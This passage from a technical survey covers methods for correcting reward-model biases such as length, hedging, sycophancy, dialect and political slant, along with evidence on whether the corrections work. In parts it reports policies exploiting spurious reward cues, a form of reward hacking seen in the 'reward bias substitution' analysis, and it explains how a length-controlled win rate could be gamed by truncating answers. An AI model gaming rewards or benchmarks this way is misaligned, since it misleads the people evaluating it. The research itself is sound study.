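No one has reported testing any of these methods for changing labels or data on a reward model's preference between dialects. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, earlier audits of bias against AAL, including the one by Mire and colleagues, offered no remedy. The paper's own remedy adjusts a language model's internal activations as the model writes and leaves the training data unchanged.

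Reward models are worse at picking the better reply when both replies are in AAL, so developers could train them on ordinary pairs with both replies translated into AAL and the labels unchanged. This should be uncontroversial because it doesn't require deciding which dialect a chatbot should use. Barnhart and colleagues trained models on translated preference examples, but they tested for stereotypes about AAL speakers and did not test whether a reward model could pick the better of two AAL replies.

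Removing the penalty for AAL itself would require pairs that contain the same reply in AAL and SAE. Labeling the two versions as tied is a better fit than always marking the SAE version as worse, which could create a bias against SAE. But ties built from rule-based translations like Mire and colleagues' would teach a reward model to ignore garbled words, and selecting ties by score gap could make this worse by picking the most garbled translations first. AAL speakers would therefore need to write the replies or check them.

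Labeling the two versions a tie makes sense only when the user has not asked for either dialect, and even then some AAL speakers would consider the AAL reply worse. If the user has asked for AAL, the pair should be labeled like any other.

Reweighting and relabelling are less promising here because AAL is rare in preference data. Neither method can supply examples that the data lack.

### Applying them to political slant

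Preference data can change a model's political leaning. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on left-leaning or right-leaning preference data, and the models moved towards the side they were trained on. They set out to create a slant, so their results offer little evidence about how to reach neutrality. Removing political content is not enough either, because reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only to recognise true statements still tended to lean left.

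When a left-leaning and a right-leaning text are labelled a tie, the loss is lowest if they score equally, so a developer wouldn't have to guess how much right-leaning data would balance a left lean. The least contentious ties would pair texts that make the same claim in each side's vocabulary, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". Even these texts may differ in quality, because one term can be more precise or more familiar to the reader.

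Pairs of opposing policies are harder to label. A developer could treat the two TwinViews statements on paid family leave as a tie, but someone who thinks one policy is clearly better would disagree. The developer would be deciding that the reward model should stay neutral on the issue, and raters cannot settle whether it should. For factual disputes, such as the cause of recent global warming, a tie would teach the model to score a false claim as highly as a true one.

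Developers would also have to keep some political pairs out of training. If they trained the reward model on every TwinViews pair as a tie, equal scores on TwinViews would no longer show whether the model was neutral on other statements or in full answers.

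## Correcting the reward score

Developers can also leave the labels and training data alone and correct the reward model's scores. Most of these corrections need no retraining, so a developer can apply them to a reward model that someone else built. Lamparth and colleagues describe several of them as a single operation, in which the developer picks a feature, estimates how much the score depends on it, and subtracts that part:

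corrected score = score − *b* × feature.

Here *b* is the number of points the reward model adds for one unit of the feature, such as 100 words of length. The methods differ in how they find *b* and in whether they measure the feature in the text or inside the reward model.

### Length penalties

In the simplest method, the developer chooses *b* by hand. A common choice is 0.001 points per character, so an answer loses 1 point for every 1,000 characters. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried this penalty on several open reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. It had no effect on one and made another worse at ranking chatbots, because reward models score on different scales.

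A penalty can also reverse a bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used an open reward model, GRM, to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The best answer was longer than the worst for 54.9% of prompts without a penalty and only 25.7% with one.

### Four answers before and after a regression

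A developer can estimate *b* by regressing score on length. Suppose a reward model scores four answers to a question about how to fix a punctured bicycle tyre. Each score is the answer's true quality, which the developer cannot see, plus an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points per 100 words.

| Answer | Words | True quality | Score | Score after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, leaves out steps | 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
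| Good summary | 200 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Vague and padded | 300 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Complete instructions | 400 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The best-fitting line through the four scores rises by 1 point per 100 words, so the correction subtracts 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The padded answer had outscored the short one and now correctly scores lower. But the complete instructions, which are the best answer and had the highest score, now wrongly rank below the summary.

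The slope is 1 point per 100 words because the bonus adds 0.5 and quality itself rises by 0.5 in this sample. Subtracting only the bonus would have recovered the true quality of all four answers, but the developer cannot tell from the scores and lengths alone how much of the slope comes from the bonus.

### Fitting a curve

The effect of length on scores need not follow a straight line. Huang and colleagues therefore assume only that

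score = quality + bias(length),

where the bias changes gradually with length. They estimate it with a form of local regression known as LOWESS or LOESS. At each length, the method fits a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then gives outliers less weight and fits again. The correction subtracts the height of the resulting curve from each answer's score. For 300,000 answers, this takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

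Across 33 reward models, the average size of the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining the curve with the length penalty raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, and no model lost more than about 1 point.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Hu and colleagues found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so this assumption will often be false. When it is false, the curve removes points that long answers deserve, as the line did in the bicycle example.

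Shinoda and colleagues tested the curve and the penalty on RM-Bench, where the more elaborate answer is better in the easy comparisons and worse in the hard ones.

| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

The curve made GRM almost neutral, but it left FsfairX, another open reward model, with a clear preference for plainer answers. Overall accuracy changed by less than 1 point for both models, so the gains on hard comparisons roughly matched the losses on easy ones. The overcorrection may be partly due to using a single curve for the answers to every prompt. *One Bias After Another* points out that removing the correlation between length and score across all prompts does not necessarily remove it among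 the answers to any one prompt.

### Win rates at equal length

Researchers use the same idea to correct evaluations. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/*s*) + ψγ).

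Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and ψγ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length term to zero gives the win rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length. Arena's style control applies much the same method to human votes.

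Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. After it, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this increase is not strong (*p* = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so the closer match suggests only that the AI judge had a stronger length bias than they did.

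A developer could exploit the correction by cutting all but a model's best answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the bad results to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Whether a reward correction looks successful can also depend on which win rate is used. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on labels from GRM. Adding a length penalty to GRM raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%, but lowered its ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. The average answer became 28% shorter. If some of the lost text was useful, the length-controlled figure overstates the improvement.

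### A separate output for length

A reward model can also learn to separate length from quality during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output layers, or heads, one producing a quality score *Q* and the other a length score *L*. The model is trained on ordinary preference pairs, using *Q* + *L* as the score in the usual loss, with these extra terms:

|corr(*Q*, length)| − corr(*L*, length) + |**w**_Q · **w**_L|.

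The first term pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the second pushes the length score to follow length closely. The last term keeps the two heads' weights, **w**_Q and **w**_L, perpendicular, so that they use different parts of the model's representation. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on *Q* alone.

The correlation between score and length almost disappeared, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell further, from 86.8% to 82.4%, on pairs where raters had preferred the longer answer. On pairs where they had preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, so the corrected model still chose the longer answer in more than half of them.

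### Prompts where length matters

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate because they ignored length's legitimate influence. The *ODIN* results fit this argument, as do the fitted curve's results on RM-Bench's easy comparisons. The average loss in accuracy can be small even if the correction does serious harm on certain prompts, such as a request for a detailed lesson plan, which needs a long answer.

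Bu's team changes how much length counts depending on the context. In the formula for subtracting a feature, this would mean a different *b* for each kind of prompt, which could be negative where answers are usually too short. They report that their method reduced needless verbosity and improved the quality of answers. Its success depends on recognising when length matters, which a single penalty or curve does not do.

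### Removing a direction from the representation

Corrections can also act inside the reward model. *One Bias After Another* tested this on four recent reward models and one from 2023. Just before the final layer, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, or vector, **h**. To find the direction in which this vector moves when an answer becomes longer, the researchers averaged the vectors of verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p**, called a linear probe. They then removed each response's component along it:

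**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**.

If the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum, **w** · **h**, the new score is

corrected score = score − (**w** · **p**) × (**p** · **h**).

This has the same form as subtracting a penalty. The feature is now **p** · **h**, the reward model's internal measure of length, and *b* comes from the model's own weights instead of a regression. A correlation between length and quality in a sample of scores therefore doesn't inflate *b*. But if the verbose examples also explain things better, **p** will capture some of that quality.

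The test for length used maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a verbose right answer. The wrong answers and the concise right answers averaged about 180 words, and the verbose right answers averaged 477. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer to the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer | Verbose right answer, corrected |
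|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model rewarded length, but the four newer ones penalised it, probably because their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers. A standard length penalty would make the newer models worse. Removing the direction works whether a model favours long or short answers, and it changed the newer models' accuracy on concise answers by less than 1 point.

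The same method nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy from hedging the right answer. On the general knowledge exam, the leading Skywork model had almost always preferred the unhedged version of a right answer. After the correction, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not.

The reward models also had a position bias, meaning their accuracy depended on where the right option appeared in a list. On maths questions, the standard deviation of the older model's accuracy across four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For the Allen Institute's model it fell only from 10.8 to 7.9, and for the leading Skywork model it did not fall.

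Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction. It did not change after the correction for hedging, and it fell to 69.3% after the corrections for length and position. Removing a bias direction completely can still discard useful information. In a test of stated confidence similar to one by Leng and colleagues, the leading Skywork model's preferred confidence level had a correlation of 0.35 with whether the model ranked the right answer first. Removing the confidence directions completely reduced the correlation to 0.13, while removing half of the component along each direction left it unchanged.

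### Biases that one direction does not capture

*One Bias After Another* found that sycophancy resists this kind of correction. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred a reply that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. On the general knowledge exam, removing a direction for agreement reduced how often the Allen Institute's model agreed with wrong suggestions, from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions it had got wrong without a suggestion, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%.

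Agreement is useful when the user is right, so a developer would want to remove only agreement with mistakes. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the models' internal representations. Its AUC ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.77. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, which leaves no separate direction to remove. For length, by contrast, similar classifiers reached an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00, which fell to 0.51–0.77 after the researchers removed one direction.

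The paper also classes a preference for particular language models' styles as too complex for a linear correction. The average effect is small, but some reward models' scores correlated at 0.2 to 0.4 with how typical a response was of one language model. The evidence that this bias is complex is weaker than for sycophancy. A classifier detected style moderately well (AUC 0.66 to 0.85), and removing one direction brought it close to chance for four of the five reward models, as expected for a simple bias. The paper argues that these preferences have several sources that vary with the prompt, so removing one direction for every prompt would not work.

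### Editing neurons

Shinoda and colleagues look for individual neurons that respond to superficial features. Their method, CIRM, covers length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive or negative correlations with it across 500 examples. When the reward model scores two new answers, A and B, CIRM fixes these neurons at their median values, *m*, and compares

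R(A, *m*) − R(B, *m*).

The neurons then carry no information about how the two answers differ. CIRM fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX.

CIRM had small effects on the reward models. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the trade-offs of length penalties and fitted curves. With FsfairX, it probably avoided them because it barely changed the length bias. The preferred answer was longer in 63.2% of the pairs that FsfairX labelled before the correction and 63.4% afterwards.

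The policies trained on the corrected labels give the method more support. With labels from GRM, CIRM raised Llama 3 8B's ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. An AI judge picked the winners for both measures, and it may have some of the biases CIRM is meant to remove.

### Editing sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so fixing it can remove useful information. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to audit preference data, to try to avoid this. In *SteerRM*, the autoencoder rewrites a reward model's internal activations as a large set of features, one of which responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

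To find the features for formatting, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, a simple formatting code, and then remove only the formatting. They selected ten features, all from the reward model's first ten layers, that were consistently more active in the formatted versions. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

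SteerRM raised the average accuracy of six Llama-based reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 7.3 points, to 53.5%. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on the easy ones, to 83.0%, and by 1 point on comparisons where both answers had the same style. The accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the models' reliance on style remained. Some of that reliance may be a preference for length, which SteerRM does not target.

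The ten features also need to suit the reward model being corrected. When Sun and colleagues corrected the Tulu 3 reward model by removing the features they had found in a Skywork model, Tulu 3's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy comparisons and from 73.8% to 63.4% on comparisons with matching styles.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a correction inside the model needs sparse features, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. However, they subtracted the same vector at several layers from every answer, including plain ones with no formatting to remove. *One Bias After Another* removed only as much of a direction as each response contained, just before the final layer, and largely preserved accuracy. Its success in correcting for length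 and hedging suggests that sparse features are not always necessary.

### Dialect and political slant

These experiments did not test corrections for dialect or political slant. A developer could look for a dialect direction by comparing AAL and SAE versions of the same replies. As with ties, AAL speakers would need to write or check the AAL versions, so that the direction represents the dialect rather than garbled words.

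Political slant may be harder to remove. The models that Fulay and colleagues trained on truthfulness leaned left, which suggests that representations of truth and slant may overlap. If they do, removing a direction for slant could make a reward model worse at recognising true statements, just as removing agreement made one less likely to accept correct suggestions. A developer could check for this by testing the corrected model on factual claims that favour each side.

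## Whether a correction removes a bias or moves it

Most tests of these corrections use existing texts, such as the answers in RewardBench. But a policy trained on the corrected reward writes new texts, in which it may exploit a different cue. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Suppose a developer stops a reward model from favouring long answers. If the reward model still favours confident ones, the policy may learn to leave out hedges, which makes its answers shorter and more confident but no more accurate.

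### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the correction changed true quality, and whether it changed the average level of any spurious cue the developer didn't target.

| True quality | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue changed |
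|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"No effect" refers only to quality and the other cues, so the answers may still have become shorter. Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the targeted feature carried useful information. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the correction at several strengths to tell these causes apart. If quality rises at half strength, the full correction was too strong. If it doesn't rise at any strength, the feature was probably useful.

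One weakness of this scheme is that it counts any change in another cue, even a welcome one. A length correction that also made a policy less flattering would count as a success with side effects, or as substitution if quality stayed the same. Developers therefore need to know whether each cue increased or decreased.

### Identical scores, different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can produce identical scores on a fixed set of texts whether it succeeds, succeeds with side effects, substitutes one bias for another, or overcorrects. This holds for accuracy, win rates, the correlation between reward and length, and any combination of such measures, even if the researchers know the true quality of every text.

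The proof changes only the starting model and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test texts the same. This leaves the test scores unchanged, but the outcome depends on the starting model because different starting models write different texts.

In a simplified version, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. Length and confidence are spurious, and the correction removes only length. The three features are unrelated in the test texts, but in a starting model's own answers, length may be correlated with the other two. If so, training for length also changes confidence and quality. If the features follow a normal distribution and β is 1, removing length from the reward changes the average of each of the other two features by minus its correlation with length.

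| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, length adds nothing to quality by itself. But this starting model's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had also been raising quality. In the original proof, the correlation between length and confidence is positive, so confidence falls in the substitution example. The table makes the correlation negative to show a policy that exploits confidence more, and the theorem still holds.

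A second theorem shows that measuring true quality and the untargeted cues in the two policies' own answers is enough to tell whether a correction removed the bias or moved it. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The measurements are harder to make in practice, because researchers rarely know true quality and cannot list every spurious cue. At best, they can show that the policy did not switch to any cue they measured. Correcting several features together, as Shinoda and colleagues do with five, leaves fewer cues to exploit, but researchers still need to check the policy.

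Rankings of fixed texts also don't show changes in the scale of the scores, which affect how strongly the policy learns every habit, including good ones. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

### How well fixed tests predict training results

The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but it doesn't show that they are useless. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that they are most likely to mislead when the test texts differ from what the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench predicted fairly well how good the resulting policies were. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO.

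Other results are less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users. It compared three benchmarks with later performance and found rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37. These values appear to come from rankings of only six reward models, which would make them very imprecise.

Testing a correction with best-of-N selection takes less compute than training a policy, but it can miss problems. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models did well on its benchmark and in best-of-N selection but less well in PPO. These models had a different base model from the policy or were trained on different prompts.

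### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on general prompts with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated each setting with four random seeds. The table gives the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the largest penalty.

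| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 (161 to 179) |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% (60 to 63) |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% (29 to 52) |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% (82 to 85) |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 (0.62 to 0.69) |

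The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. At the highest setting, it also made the policy less accurate on open questions, slightly more confident, and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without a penalty caused none of them, so the penalty is the likely cause.

The evidence that the policy switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence is weaker. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from extra mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favoured confident answers in these runs, though other studies have found that reward models often do. They also did not measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions. Without the small rise in confidence, the result would count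 as overcorrection, but the loss of accuracy would still be a problem.

The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and its results varied a great deal between runs. With 1,000 TriviaQA questions, sampling error alone would give an interval of about ±3 points around the average, but the interval at the highest penalty is about ±12 points. At the lower penalty, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were not clearly significant. A penalty that only prevents answers from getting longer may therefore do little harm, though four runs per setting could be too few to detect a moderate effect.

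Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post. Rewarding short answers could therefore encourage endorsement. But the penalty did not significantly change how often the trained policies gave up correct answers when users challenged them.

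Other training experiments show that the result depends on the correction. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a reward that favoured shorter answers because long answers in its training data were less often correct. Policies trained on it wrote answers 35% shorter. After a full correction for length, the answers became 34% longer and ran into the length limit, apparently because the correction had introduced a preference for longer answers. Accuracy on competition maths rose and fell with length across the runs, so this is evidence of a new length bias and not of lower quality.

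*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a much better result with a length correction that rescales rewards. Ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the correction, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 before training to 92.8. The score does not measure whether the model also became more overconfident.

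### Two length corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections from earlier papers, the fitted curve (LOESS) and the linear probe. They applied each to five reward models and used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts.

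But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. The average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly with the curve, from 0.103 to 0.116, and fell to 0.035 with the probe. In the table, a length-adjusted win rate above 50% means that an AI judge preferred the answers chosen after the correction to those chosen before it.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With curve | With probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
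|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On maths problems it did the reverse, leaving all five reward models with a preference for longer answers. The probe brought the correlation closer to zero for every model on AlpacaEval.

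A smaller length correlation did not always mean better answers. The probe almost eliminated the Allen Institute model's correlation, but that model's win rate fell to 46.2%, the lowest in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the largest correlation after the curve was applied, yet its win rate rose slightly. So even a within-prompt measure of length bias can't replace a measure of quality.

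The comparison between the methods also needs some caution, because three of the researchers had helped develop the probe in *One Bias After Another* and they tested the curve at only one strength. With the curve, every win rate was within 2 points of 50%. The largest loss was on maths problems, where the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Thirty published methods

In a survey of 30 papers on correcting preference training, Lamparth and colleagues found none with the evidence needed to certify success.

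| Evidence about the policy's quality | Papers |
|---|---|
| It fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| It rose, but the authors did not measure enough other cues | 12 |
| The authors did not isolate the correction's effect on it | 13 |

The first row does not mean that five methods failed. The evidence on two of them, the curve and the probe, comes from the re-test, where they also helped some reward models. Two other papers tested the same simple method, balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, and one of them, by Bu's team, used it only as a baseline for the team's own method. The fifth paper added a length penalty to DPO, and the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting. Its authors considered the drop insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

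The 12 papers with gains are evidence that corrections can work. In one, a correction raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5%. In another, human judges preferred the corrected policy in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Harmful substitution could still explain such results if the judges overlooked a loss of accuracy, though nobody has shown that this happened in these cases. Judges could miss such a loss because assertive wording can hide mistakes, and none of the 30 papers measured the trained policy's confidence.

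*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) is among the 13 undetermined papers, although it trained two policies with 8 billion parameters and reported no loss of reasoning or knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues object that its results do not separate the removal of bias from a general improvement, which is a reason not to certify the method. The results are still evidence against the idea that length corrections usually damage a policy.

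Certification is also stricter than most developers need, because it requires that no other spurious cue change at all. A developer might reasonably accept a correction that makes answers much more accurate and slightly more formal. The survey's practical lesson is that developers need measurements of the side effects to make that choice.

### Measurements for a dialect or political correction

A developer correcting a reward model for dialect or political slant could adapt Lamparth and colleagues' checklist. The table lists suggested measurements for comparing answers from policies trained with and without the correction.

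| Measurement | Dialect correction | Political correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted feature | Share of replies in AAL when users ask for it, when they write in AAL, and otherwise | Slant, as rated separately by people on the left and right |
| True quality | Accuracy and safety on the same questions in AAL and SAE, and clarity as rated by AAL speakers | Accuracy on facts that favour each side, and coverage of both sides' main arguments on questions of values |
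| Other cues | Length, confidence, formality, slang, misspellings and stereotypes | Length, hedging, vagueness, refusals and agreement with the user's stated politics |

These measurements would show whether a policy had replaced one problem with another. A policy rewarded for African American Language might add slang and misspellings without using its grammar correctly. A policy penalised for political slant might become vague or refuse to answer.

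The measure of quality has to be independent of the reward. If an AI judge shares the reward model's bias against AAL, a successful dialect correction will look like a loss of quality. AAL speakers should therefore rate the replies, and researchers should check facts against known answers.

Best-of-N selection may be a poor test for dialect because AAL replies are rare. If a starting model writes one reply in 100 in AAL, a set of 16 will contain an AAL reply only about 15% of the time. The correction would then seem to have little effect, even if it had changed the scores a lot. Researchers could include prompts that ask for AAL, but they would also need ordinary prompts to check that the policy doesn't start using AAL with people who don't want it.

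The developer should estimate the correction from at least two sources, since the result can depend on the texts and raters used. For dialect, these could be chatbot replies and social media posts by AAL speakers. For politics, they could be labels from left-leaning and right-leaning raters. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using at least two starting models from different families. Their results varied so much between seeds that each setting would need several training runs, probably more than four to detect a modest loss of accuracy.
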